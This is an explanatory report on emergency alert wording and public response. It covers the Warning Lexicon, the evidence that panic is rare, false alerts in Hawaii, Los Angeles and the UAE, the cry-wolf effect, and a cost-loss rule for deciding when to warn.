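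Sutton reports that the team repeated the experiment with 1,676 people in Detroit, Phoenix, San Diego, St. Louis and Tampa, replacing two of the hazards with flash floods and a criminal suspect at large, and that the Lexicon messages did better in every city. This replication is some reassurance, but an independent test would be useful because the same team wrote the Lexicon and ran both tests, and Sutton has a consulting business that helps agencies apply the research.

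Both experiments deliberately measured perceptions, not behaviour. Sutton, Olson and Waugh argue that asking people what they would do in an imaginary emergency isn't much better, because participants can't see the sky or the neighbours leaving, overestimate how readily they would act when nothing is at stake, and don't face the obstacles of a real evacuation. These are good reasons not to rely on stated intentions. It is plausible that someone who understands and believes a warning will act sooner, and the older field studies suggest this, but neither experiment measured how quickly people acted.

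### One tornado warning, written twice

Suppose that a tornado has touched down beside the high school in Elm Fork, an invented town. A hurried writer might produce this:

> TORNADO WARNING. A dangerous storm is heading for your area. Take shelter.

It has 74 characters and would fit on the oldest compatible phone. A more complete version, adapted from the Lexicon's wording, uses 338 of the 360 characters:

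> National Weather Service: TORNADO on the ground near Elm Fork High School, moving northeast toward downtown Elm Fork. It can destroy buildings and throw debris, causing injury or death. GO NOW to an interior room on the lowest floor of a sturdy building. COVER your head and face with your arms, a coat or a blanket. Warning ends 5:45 PM.

| Element | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
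| Source | Missing | National Weather Service |
| Hazard | Named, with no consequences | Named, with consequences |
| Location | "Your area", which counts as missing | Near the high school, heading downtown |
| Time | Missing | Now, until 5:45 p.m. |
| Protective action | Present but vague | Where to go and what to cover |
| Score | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Someone who receives the first version has to find out who sent it, where the storm is and how long there is to act. They also have to decide what "shelter" means, which is easy enough in a house with a basement but not in a mobile home. The second version at least specifies a sturdy building, and it takes perhaps 15 or 20 seconds to read, much less time than a phone call to a relative. Calling the storm a "monster" in either version would not answer any of the reader's questions.

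The scoring is easy to game. Adding "now" to the end of the first version would earn the point for time, though the reader would still not know when the tornado was due. The second version gives no arrival time for downtown, and the remaining 22 characters are too few for the Lexicon's advice to drivers not to park under an overpass. Length is also a problem for the templates in the supplement by Sutton, Olson and Waugh, who did not trim them to 360 characters. They note that they have not tested these examples with the public.

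### A hurricane with days of notice

A hurricane gives people time to mill, or check and discuss the warning before acting, and much of this does no harm. Someone who hears on Tuesday about a storm due on Friday can check other forecasts, phone a cousin inland and still have time to fill the tank and leave. The danger is that people keep checking instead of leaving. A warning sent three days ahead therefore needs to say when to start leaving and when the shelters and roads will no longer be safe, because "now" is little use that early.

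The Lexicon's template for use before a hurricane has blanks for the storm's expected arrival time, the hour from which people in a named area should leave, and the deadline for reaching a public shelter. It also has a line for anyone who is alone and unable to leave, and others on supplies, documents and loose garden furniture. Because the forecast may change, the writer can choose whether to say that damage "may" or "will" occur.

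Once the hurricane arrives, the advice changes from leaving to sheltering. In their supplement's template for that stage, Sutton, Olson and Waugh advise people to stay in an interior room or on the lowest level of a sturdy building, away from windows, and wait for an all-clear. Following the earlier instruction to leave could now put someone on a flooded road. But people in low-lying places need to move to higher ground if there is flooding, and anyone trapped by water should go up, so a hurricane alert has to make clear which danger it concerns.

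Warnings issued over several days can also seem to contradict each other. Mileti and Sorensen advised officials to repeat in each update what they last announced, what has changed and why. Otherwise people who compare two messages may decide that the authorities don't know what they're doing, when in fact the storm has changed course. They also found that officials can rarely give people at risk too many warnings, although in a long emergency repeating the same information eventually stops helping.

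### An attack in progress

An attack usually leaves no time for an advance message, and the Lexicon doesn't include one. Its impact statement for an active shooter is "You could be shot, injured, or killed." The template then tells people to stay indoors, lock and block the doors, and wait for instructions. That is reasonable for somebody three streets away, but a person in the same corridor as the gunman may need to run. The Lexicon also contains statements for running, hiding and, as a last resort, fighting. A phone alert goes to everybody in the area, so the writer has to make clear who should do what, for example by naming the building that people should get away from.

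Officials also tend to know less about an attacker than about a tornado. Radar can track a tornado, but police may not know where an attacker is or whether there are two. Mileti and Sorensen's advice for bomb threats, to admit the uncertainty and keep the instruction firm, applies here too. Acting on a location that is ten minutes old may be dangerous, so the warning should include the time with any location it gives.

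Even the sound of an alert can be a problem for people who are hiding. The Lexicon's advice on hiding includes switching off the phone's ringer, but a phone alert normally plays a loud tone. The FCC has approved alerts without the tone, mainly for other reasons, but Sutton testified that it was uncertain when they would be fully in use. She also noted that researchers have paid limited attention to the active-threat messages that universities routinely send. The published tests covered a police incident and a suspect at large, which are related to active threats but much less frightening.

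People who have locked themselves in also need to know when to come out. Sutton gives two versions of an all-clear message for a bomb threat in Portland. The incomplete one says that the earlier message is "cancelled" and the shelter orders "lifted", which could mean that the threat was false, that it is over, or that someone sent the alert by mistake. The complete one says that the threat is contained, the area is safe and people may return. In an experiment on messages of this kind, complete ones reduced information seeking and made it easier for people to decide what to do next.

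## Do alarming alerts make people panic?

Alarming alerts frighten people, but they seldom cause panic as disaster researchers define it. This matters because officials who expected panic have held back warnings that people needed. A false alert can also do a good deal of harm without causing panic, as one in Hawaii did in January 2018.

### Fear, flight and panic

People discussing AI now regularly claim that false or sensational text causes panic. In York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*, Ali Asgary and Maleknaz Nayebi argue that disinformation can do significant harm in a disaster "by spreading confusion and panic". They reason that people under stress rely on mental shortcuts, and that emotional, sensational material gets more attention and more shares. This is a sensible explanation of why a fake would spread, but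 it doesn't show that its readers would panic. Asgary and Nayebi also write that people usually check information about a threat with officials, reputable media, friends and neighbours. This checking, known as milling, is close to the opposite of panic. Most of the other harms they list, such as misdirected resources and unnecessary or delayed evacuations, don't depend on panic.

In everyday speech, "panic" often just means strong fear. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, found two main uses among scholars. The older is extreme and groundless fear, and the other is flight in which people drop even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, combines the two, defining panic as irrational, groundless or hysterical flight with complete disregard for others. By this definition,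 crying or running from a burning building isn't panic.

People can use the word "panic" so loosely that it describes nearly the opposite behavior. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a fire official reported "absolute unrestrained panic" in the ruined building. Auf der Heide points out that the official was complaining about how hard it was to keep people from going in.

The strict definition makes panic rarer by excluding a lot of dangerous behaviour. A frightened crowd that crushes people at a locked door may not count as panic, because nobody in it was irrational or selfish. Quarantelli, who spent his career on the subject, eventually concluded that social scientists should stop using the term. For anyone writing warnings, it is more useful to ask what people did and whether it put them or others in more danger.

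### The evidence that panic is rare

Much of the evidence comes from the Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli co-founded and which is now at the University of Delaware. Its researchers interview the people involved at the scene of disasters. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes a letter in which Quarantelli, relying on memory rather than a count, could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of anything that might be called panic in nearly 700 field studies. Clarke agrees that panic is rare, but admits that there is no statistical proof, because nobody has done a full survey of disasters.

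Auf der Heide describes a study by P. G. Wood of 952 building fires and more than 2,000 people. About 5% of the people did something that increased their risk, but Wood found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour. Canter and colleagues interviewed people after fires in houses, larger residential buildings and hospitals, and found that when people wasted time or did something dangerous, it was usually because they were trying to make sense of uncertain information. This matters for warnings because they are supposed to supply the missing information.

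Newspaper reports of panic have often been wrong. When Hurricane Carla approached Texas in 1961, headlines reported that more than 100,000 people were fleeing "in near panic". According to Auf der Heide, 70–80% of the people on Galveston Island stayed there, and some later boasted of holding beach parties during the storm. Those who left did so calmly.

Two radio programmes more closely resemble a fabricated alert. In 1938 an American drama presented an invasion from Mars as news, and a well-known book by Hadley Cantril described listeners fleeing. Quarantelli notes that only 12% of the audience gave the story any credence, and that Cantril took the accounts of flight from newspapers, not from the survey in the book. Later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Karl Erik Rosengren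 and colleagues then surveyed the public and found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme and fewer than 1% had done anything in response, none of whom had fled. Still, 12% of a national audience is a lot of people, and an official alert on every phone is much easier to believe than a radio programme that listeners could check by changing the station.

Auf der Heide lists four conditions that usually have to occur together before people panic: they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Without some hope of escape, as in a sunken submarine, people don't tend to panic. According to *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster*, the presence of familiar people has a calming effect, and their absence makes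 flight more likely.

A phone alert about a hurricane creates almost none of these conditions for a family at home, but an alert about a gunman could come much closer in a packed nightclub with one visible exit. This is a good reason to be more careful with automatic alerts about shootings than with those about the weather, even if panic is rare overall.

### When a false alarm does make a crowd run

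False alarms in which crowds ran are the hardest cases for the view that panic is rare. Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022), in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, searched ten years of British news reports and found 126 incidents in which people mistakenly thought they were under attack or in similar danger. In 26 of these, the reports clearly described groups of people running. Running injured 19 people, 16 of them on Oxford Street in London on 24 November 2017, when hundreds of shoppers fled from what seems to have been a noisy altercation between two men at the underground station. The events that set off the 26 incidents injured 47 people, including 27 affected by an unknown gas at London City Airport and 11 hurt in a car crash at the Natural History Museum.

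Barr and colleagues describe pushing, trampling and other competitive behaviour as relatively rare because it occurred in fewer than half of the 26 incidents. That description is generous, since "fewer than half" could mean as many as 12, and news reports can't show what share of each crowd was pushing. Reporters also miss small incidents and may exaggerate large ones, as the articles mentioned pushing and trampling more often than the videos showed it. The low number of injuries is stronger evidence that such behaviour was rare, and many people in these crowds walked, filmed or went to see what was happening.

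The people who ran on Oxford Street also had reasons. Official British advice for a terrorist attack is to run first. *Explaining a collective false alarm*, based on interviews with 39 people about the incident, found that recent attacks had made them quicker to interpret ambiguous signals as a threat, and that some fled because they saw others fleeing. People cooperated only sporadically. A false report of a shooter that reached hundreds of phones on a crowded street might therefore cause a similar flight and a few injuries, although neither an official alert nor an app started the one on Oxford Street.

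### Officials who expected panic

Many people responsible for public safety believe that disasters cause mass panic. Drury, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, and colleagues surveyed police officers, civilian safety professionals, stewards at sports events and members of the public, and found that they endorsed this idea but rejected the related idea that disasters leave people helpless. Auf der Heide argues that officials who expect panic may hesitate to issue warnings because they think the panic will do more damage than the disaster.

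A fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed about 165 people in 1977, and British newspapers blamed panic. Almost all of the victims died in the Cabaret Room, where people were the last in the club to hear about the fire. Staff and customers urged each other to stay calm and sometimes played down the danger, and the comedians on stage continued their act after the announcement. People lined up at the exits, and the screaming and pushing began only when smoke and flames entered the room. Clarke concludes that more of them would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. The room also held about three times as many people as its exits could handle, so a better announcement would not have saved everyone.

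During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives failed to tell the public, and even government officials, how serious the situation was. Clarke quotes them as explaining that they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern".

The October 2017 wildfires in northern California are a more recent but less clear example. Sonoma County did not send a Wireless Emergency Alert as the fires reached suburbs where people were asleep. A county spokeswoman told Skoloff and Blood (2017), in *Emergency alerts get scrutiny after deadly wildfires*, that officials had decided against an alert because it could panic people who were not in danger, and the resulting traffic would delay emergency vehicles. In KTVU's *Why didn't officials sound mass wildfire alert?*, the county sheriff also mentioned a fear of causing panic. But The Press Democrat's *Sonoma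 County did not consider using mass cellphone alerts* reports that the staff trained to send such alerts did not discuss sending one that night. Their manager, Chris Helgren, had already ruled out using the system because he doubted that it could target an area smaller than the whole county.

Part of the reason was technical, and the concern was fair at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *More than 60 deaths in fires, floods expose weaknesses* (2018) confirms that carriers could then respond to a request for a targeted alert by sending it to an entire county. Helgren's worry about blocked roads doesn't depend on panic either, since thousands of calm drivers can block a narrow road. But the county's alternative, telephoning people, was worse. The newspaper's analysis found that the first calls went to fewer than 10% of the households in danger, and that less than a third of those calls were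 answered. Neighbouring Lake County sent a wide phone alert telling people to get out, and KTVU reported no deaths there. Lake County is smaller and faced a different fire, so this is only weak evidence that an alert would have saved lives in Sonoma.

People more often respond too little than panic. Santa Barbara County estimated that only about 15% of residents in the mandatory evacuation zone left before the mudslides of January 2018. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) suggest that researchers study panic among officials as well as officials' fear that the public will panic, though they call their argument evocative rather than definitive.

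### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

In the Los Angeles Times report, an emergency official cites the Hawaii alert as proof that a mishandled phone alert can create panic. The Hawaii alert did not involve AI, but it is the best available test of that claim because it was official, terrifying and false, and it went to a whole state.

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones in Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way to the state. It ended, "SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

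The alert was sent during a drill. According to WLRN (2018), a supervisor started the exercise with a recorded call that included both "This is not a drill" and "Exercise, Exercise, Exercise". An officer on the next shift mistook the call for a real warning and sent the alert, which no second person had to approve.

By 8:10 officials had received the alert on their own phones and begun to cancel it, according to the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). But the plans for the exercise included no procedure for an all-clear. The state's emergency agency first announced the mistake on social media at 8:20, and the correction didn't reach phones until 8:45, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) attributes the delay to local officials' belief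 that they needed federal approval. A real missile would have arrived in 12 to 15 minutes, so even the social media announcement came at about the time people expected it to hit.

The Congressional Research Service wrote four days later that there had been reports of "widespread fear and panic". The fear is beyond doubt. To find out about the panic, Gissing and Avci collected interviews that 207 people had given to the media and coded what they said. Fifty-one described themselves as fearful, 21 as panicked and 13 as calm. The researchers counted 136 people as having taken some protective action, which is a broad category:

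| What people said they did | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Tried to shelter in the building they were in | 43 |
| Called or texted others to alert them | 23 |
| Called or texted others to express their feelings | 22 |
| Packed emergency items | 17 |
| Gathered family members | 16 |
| Left a building to find shelter elsewhere | 15 |
| Left an open space to find shelter | 12 |

Only the people in the three rows about shelter, at most 70, did what the alert asked. Messaging one's parents is understandable, but it doesn't protect anyone from a missile. Another 16 people said they took no action, seven of them because they thought nothing could be done.

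None of these actions looks like panic in the strict sense. Respondents saw others running (25 mentions) and crying (26), but running towards a building is a sensible response to a missile warning. Journalists tend to interview people with dramatic stories, which should make panic look more common than it was. But the interviews could also understate panic, because few people would tell a reporter that they had pushed a stranger out of the way.

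DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, instead surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most respondents did not seek shelter immediately. They looked for more information by checking news sites and social media and watching what other people did. Gissing and Avci's results differed somewhat. They estimated from people's first reactions that 64 of the 207 people they studied may not have tried to confirm the alert at all. Neither sample represents Hawaii's population, so the true proportion who tried to confirm the alert is unknown. In both studies, people were frightened but mostly tried to do something sensible.

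Milling helped in this case because the people who checked were more likely to learn that the alert was false. If the missile had been real, many of them would have been on their phones for most of the 12 minutes they had to take shelter.

### Distress that outlasted the correction

The best-documented harm in Hawaii was psychological. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues analysed 14,530 original tweets, 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people took in the news, passed it on, asked whether it was true and expressed terror. Afterwards, anger and mistrust of the authorities appeared, along with complaints that nobody had known how to take shelter. One person asked, "What shelter is there for a missile?" The study identified themes but did not count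 the tweets in each, so it can't show how common each reaction was.

Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver measured how long the anxiety lasted, using 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 users who were probably in Hawaii, posted between six weeks before the alert and 18 days after it (UC Irvine, 2019). The share of tweets containing words such as "afraid" or "worried" was normally about 3%, and it jumped to about 8% on the day of the alert (Warren, 2019, *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*). It rose throughout the 38 minutes and took two days to settle.

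The alert's effect varied with how anxious people's tweets had been in the weeks before. Among users who had tweeted no anxious words, use of such words took 41 hours to level off, and it stayed higher than before the alert. Among those who had tweeted some, it took 23 hours. A small group who had been the most anxious used fewer anxious words afterwards, which Jones and Silver had not expected. They suggest that an apparent brush with death may have put other worries in perspective, but because the group was small and started unusually high, some of the drop could simply be a return to its usual level.

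Counting words is a crude way to measure feelings. Someone who tweeted on Sunday about how afraid they had been on Saturday would raise the count even if they were calm by then. But DeYoung and colleagues, using a quite different method, also found lingering symptoms associated with traumatic stress. The alert probably distressed many people for hours and some for days.

The timing also shows that a correction achieves little if it doesn't reach as widely as the alert. Well before 8:45, officials and a member of Congress had tweeted that the alert was false, and 35,000 users shared those tweets. Anxious tweets still kept increasing until the correction went out to phones, radio and television. Silver noted that some people didn't know whether to believe the earlier tweets. Nobody can test what a correction at 8:11 would have done, but it probably wouldn't have made things worse.

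### Fear with and without something to do

Frightening people can be useful. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by making them afraid, like the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. The best-known theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. According to this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

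People who see a serious threat and a workable way to protect themselves try to control the danger, for example by going to the basement. If they see no workable way to protect themselves, they try to control their fear instead. They may decide that the warning is exaggerated, avoid thinking about it, or give up. More fear then gives them more reason to avoid the warning.

Several of the reactions in Hawaii fit this model. The alert convinced people of the threat, partly because 36 of the people in Gissing and Avci's sample had connected it with the tension between the United States and North Korea. It did much less to convince them that they could protect themselves. Eighteen people said they did not know what to do, and DeYoung and colleagues recorded some fatalism, although official guidance was to shelter in a building or other substantial structure. The television alert was more detailed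 than the phone alert. According to TheBlaze's *Remember the false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018), it told people to stay indoors well away from windows, and told drivers to pull over and go into a building or lie on the floor. None of the studies compared people who saw the television text with people who saw only the phone text, so the fit with the theory is only suggestive.

The theory also helps explain why people can underreact or overreact to vague warnings. Auf der Heide reports that people usually reinterpret a vague warning as harmless. When the danger is unfamiliar or invisible, such as chemicals or radiation, they occasionally assume the worst and leave without being told to. A vague text about a thunderstorm is therefore likely to prompt too little action, while one about a gas leak could lead people to leave areas that were never at risk.

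### How strong the words should be

Warning writers distinguish between impact-based wording, which describes what a hazard will do, and fear-based wording, which tries to frighten the reader. The two overlap, because a truthful description of a violent tornado is frightening. Impact-based wording is preferable because it informs people. In Auf der Heide's example, a forecast that the river will crest five feet above flood stage may mean less to people than a forecast that it will cover the courthouse stairs. Someone who knows the courthouse can work out whether their own house will flood.

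The New York test of the Warning Lexicon can't isolate the effect of describing impacts, because its messages also differed in other ways, and it didn't include deliberately frightening language. An experiment on whether such language helps would have to keep the facts and instructions the same, change only the emotional wording, and measure both belief in the source and the intention to act. Measuring intentions alone could be misleading, because a message might lead more people to say they would leave while also convincing more people that the forecasters were exaggerating.

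Until such evidence settles the matter for a given hazard, alerts should probably use strong words only to give information about the danger. "You could die if you stay" belongs in a hurricane warning for a street that the sea is likely to cover, provided the warning also gives a time to leave and a place to go. "This tornado can destroy houses" is appropriate when a violent tornado is on the ground. Officials who soften such sentences to prevent panic risk a more common problem, which is that people don't act on the warning. "Monster storm" is less useful because it fits a severe thunderstorm and a category 5 hurricane equally well, and an app that uses it for the thunderstorm has no stronger term left for the hurricane. During an attack, "shots fired inside the library" helps people decide which way to go, while "bloodbath on campus" only frightens them, including those who are nowhere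 near the library.

A message can also sound urgent without being very useful. The Hawaii alert was 88 characters long, just under the 90-character limit at the time, and 20 of those characters were "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Those words couldn't prove that the alert was genuine, since anyone can write them, and they had already misled the officer who sent it. For a real missile, "GO INSIDE NOW. STAY AWAY FROM WINDOWS." could have replaced the last two sentences and saved six characters.

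## What does a false alert do to trust and to later response?

People who have sheltered because of a false alarm might ignore the next alert, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The evidence for it is mixed, and a single false alarm probably has only a small effect. The size of the effect matters because the easiest way to avoid false alarms is to warn less often, which means missing some real dangers.

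### Two tornado surveys that disagree

Weather researchers usually measure false alarms with the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. The share of quiet days that have a warning is a different measure, and it is far smaller. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings have been false, so a family that shelters at every warning will usually shelter when no tornado comes.

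Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found some evidence that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios are less likely to protect themselves. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned households in 17 places within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning, and asked 804 people whether they had taken any protective action. Their regression coefficients imply that if a county's ratio is ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action are about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing are about 39% lower.

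Having no family emergency plan made a bigger difference. It was associated with a drop of more than half in the odds of acting, about the same as for a 38-point rise in the false-alarm ratio. Persuading families to make a plan might therefore do more good than modestly improving the radar, if the plan itself helps and the difference isn't due to the kind of family that makes one.

Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about their result. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part, and the sample was older, whiter and more female than the counties it came from. A more serious weakness is that everyone in a county has the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews provide at most 17 different values of it. The places surveyed included the Bronx and rural Oklahoma, which differ in many ways besides their tornado warnings.

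Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, looked for the same link in a summer 2016 online survey of 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states and did not find it. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in people's counties predicted whether they said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of what a cry-wolf effect would predict. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also shelter more often.

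The two studies used different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent storm and had a separate category for sheltering, where the effect was largest. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado and counted both going to a safe place and collecting supplies as action. Most of their respondents also lived in counties with very high false-alarm ratios, so there were few people to compare them with.

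### Deaths, sirens and a laboratory test

Deaths and injuries are easier to count than people who take shelter. Lim and colleagues describe work by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, even after allowing for tornado frequency, strength and warning time. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier work by the same economists that found a 29–40% increase in casualties. This is a large effect, but the data don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for other reasons.

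After the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. James Spann, a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, says false alarms "killed people" that year. Both may well be right about Joplin's sirens, but survivors' explanations of why they hesitated are weaker evidence than a comparison with places that had fewer false alarms would be.

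Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory experiment by setting the false-alarm ratio themselves. At the University of Washington, LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice that was wrong more often for some groups than for others. PreventionWeb calls the results the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a false-alarm effect, because lowering the ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions are defensible, since very high ratios led to worse decisions but lowering the ratio slightly made little difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more.

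Failing to warn people can also lower trust. According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without a warning lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future tornadoes. An office that warns less often to protect its reputation could therefore damage it by missing a tornado.

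*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* describes a computer model of flood warnings in which false alarms also reduce preparedness and increase damage. But the researchers built the loss of trust into the model, so it can only illustrate the consequences of a cry-wolf effect, not confirm that one exists.

If Trainor and colleagues are right, one ordinary false alarm has a small effect. The average respondent in the southeastern surveys lived in a county with 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, about 11 of them false. One more false alarm would raise the share of warnings that were false by roughly one percentage point, and lower the odds of acting by about 2% and the odds of sheltering by about 4%. This rough calculation combines two studies and treats all false alarms alike, although people will probably remember a false missile alert for longer than a false tornado warning.

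### Why people underestimate false alarms

Respondents in the southeastern surveys guessed on average that 39% of their local tornado warnings were false, but the actual average for their counties was 87–88%. Their guesses did not correlate with the actual rates, so people in counties with an especially bad record did not know it. Trainor and colleagues found much the same. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 64.8% of their respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2.

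One reason is that the National Weather Service does not normally tell the public when a warning has proved false, and it doesn't publicise each county's yearly false alarm ratio. People have to judge from the warnings they notice and what they see afterwards, and a storm that knocks down a tree may seem to justify a tornado warning even if there was no tornado. Most households in Trainor and colleagues' study had recently had a tornado nearby, which may have made warnings seem more reliable than usual.

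People also mean different things by "false alarm". In the same study, 41.1% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, while 35.2% described a warning with no good reason behind it, such as a spotter's mistake or a lie. Another 6.8% thought of tests and faulty equipment, and 2.3% said there was no such thing. Someone who counts only unjustified warnings as false alarms could receive ten tornado warnings, see no tornado, and accurately report no false alarms.

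If people don't know the ratio, it is unclear how it could make them less likely to shelter, as it appears to. They might pick up habits from neighbours who don't take shelter, or become less alarmed by sirens without counting them, but neither study tested these explanations.

Lim and colleagues also asked people how they would respond after a false alarm:

| After false alarms, "I am more likely to ..." | Share who agreed |
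|---|---|
| Listen to future warnings and follow directions | 57.9% |
| Seek more information before deciding whether to act | 55% |
| Prepare for the next tornado warning | 49.5% |
| Second-guess future warnings | 38.3% |

Many people must have agreed with both of the first two statements. They might continue to take warnings seriously but spend longer seeking confirmation before acting, which is a problem when a tornado is ten minutes away. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, so their answers may be too flattering. They also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

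### An evacuation warning for nearly ten million people

On 9 January 2025, with several large wildfires already burning, Los Angeles County tried to warn people near a new one, the Kenneth Fire, to be ready to evacuate. The alert went to phones across the whole county of nearly ten million residents. An investigation by the office of Robert Garcia, a member of Congress, found that county staff had marked the right area, but the alerting software, made by Genasys, had failed to send the area's boundary to IPAWS, the federal alert gateway. The software also did not warn staff that the boundary was missing.

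The wording made the mistake worse. The alert referred to an evacuation warning "in your area" without naming the fire or the neighbourhood, so people 40 miles away could not tell from the text that it wasn't meant for them. If it had named the Kenneth Fire, many could have worked out the mistake in seconds. The county sent a correction after about 20 minutes, but stray copies of alerts kept reaching phones into the next day, some before dawn.

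People were frightened and angry, and some packed or left home unnecessarily. Kevin McGowan, the county's emergency management director, apologised and begged residents not to switch off alerts on their phones, because the fires were still dangerous. Nobody appears to have measured how many residents switched them off, or whether people were slower to leave when later warnings came.

### A missile warning in the United Arab Emirates

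On 26 June 2026, phones in the United Arab Emirates received a false warning of a possible missile attack. *UAE Says Technical Glitch Triggered False Missile Warning, Apologises For Emergency Alert* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the message told people to go immediately to the nearest secure building and stay away from windows, doors and open areas. The advice was good, and more specific than the Hawaii alert's. *Missile alert goes off in Dubai* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the alert startled many people in the city. The alert was the first since the United States and Iran had reached an interim ceasefire the week before, which must have made it easy to believe.

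The National's *Friday afternoon safety alerts due to 'technical malfunction', authorities say* (2026) reports that people in Abu Dhabi and Dubai received three messages from the Ministry of Interior. The number of phones that received them is not public. The second message, an all-clear, arrived within minutes, and the third told people to disregard the warning. Mishra describes some confusion, which is not surprising because an all-clear implies that a real threat has passed, while "disregard" implies that there never was one. A single follow-up saying "There was no missile. The alert was a mistake" would have been better.

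The UAE's emergency authority blamed a sudden technical fault in its early warning system and apologised the same day. Lacsina reports in *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction* that the authority also thanked residents for relying on official updates and urged them not to share information from unofficial sources. That advice is usually sound, but this time the false information had come from the official source. There are no reports of injuries, and no study of how residents responded to later alerts.

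The quick correction probably spared people in the Emirates much of the distress that people in Hawaii felt during their 38-minute wait. But it doesn't necessarily protect trust in the system, because people who learn after three minutes that an alert was false still know that the system can send a false missile warning.

### Switching alerts off

McGowan had good reason to worry about people switching off alerts, because those who do won't receive the next one. People who only doubt an alert can still look out of the window or turn on the news. American phones let users block all Wireless Emergency Alerts except national ones. A RAND survey after a national test of the system in October 2023 found that nearly 30% of Texans had switched off at least one kind, the highest share of any state.

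This doesn't show that false alarms were the reason. In October 2024 an alert woke people across Texas before 5 a.m. because someone had shot a police chief in the Panhandle, hundreds of miles from most of them. The alert was true but led to thousands of complaints to the FCC. A true alert about a distant event at that hour probably annoys many people more than a warning of a tornado that never arrives. The usual on-off settings are also crude, so someone tired of missing-child alerts may turn off only those or all alerts.

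Nautilus mentions three alerts that told subscribers the killer doll Chucky was on the loose. Such messages probably did little harm on the day, because hardly anyone could have believed them, but they give people another reason to turn alerts off.

Crime apps that generate their own alerts carry the same risk on a smaller scale. Someone who deletes an app after a false report of a shooting still receives official alerts. The greater danger is that, in the phone's settings, they turn off anything that looks like an emergency notification.

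### How many false alarms are worth it?

Because most forecasts are uncertain, officials can avoid all false alarms only by never warning anyone. Economists and meteorologists use a cost-loss rule to decide when a warning is worthwhile. Suppose acting on a warning costs C whether or not the danger is real, and avoids a loss of L if it is. If the probability of the danger is p, acting avoids an average loss of p × L. Officials should therefore warn when p × L is greater than C, which is equivalent to p being greater than C / L.

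The figures below are invented, apart from the population of Los Angeles County. A life is valued at $12 million, roughly in line with US government practice. In the tornado example, each person spends half an hour sheltering, their time is worth $20 an hour, and sheltering saves one life for every ten tornadoes. In the evacuation example, leaving costs each person $300 in travel, lodging and lost work, and saves 50 lives in total if the fire arrives.

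| | Tornado warning for 10,000 people | Evacuation of 100,000 people | Same evacuation, sent to 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting (C) | $100,000 | $30 million | $3 billion |
| Loss avoided if the danger is real (L) | $1.2 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Warn if the probability exceeds | About 8% | 5% | Never worthwhile |

In the tornado example, a warning that is false nine times out of ten is still worth sending, so an actual false-alarm ratio of 70% or 75% does not by itself show that forecasters warn too much. The evacuation costs 300 times as much as the tornado warning, but its threshold is lower because it saves many more lives. If it saved only five lives, the threshold would be 50%. Evacuations can also kill people, and two deaths on the roads would raise the cost to $54 million and the threshold from 5% to 9%.

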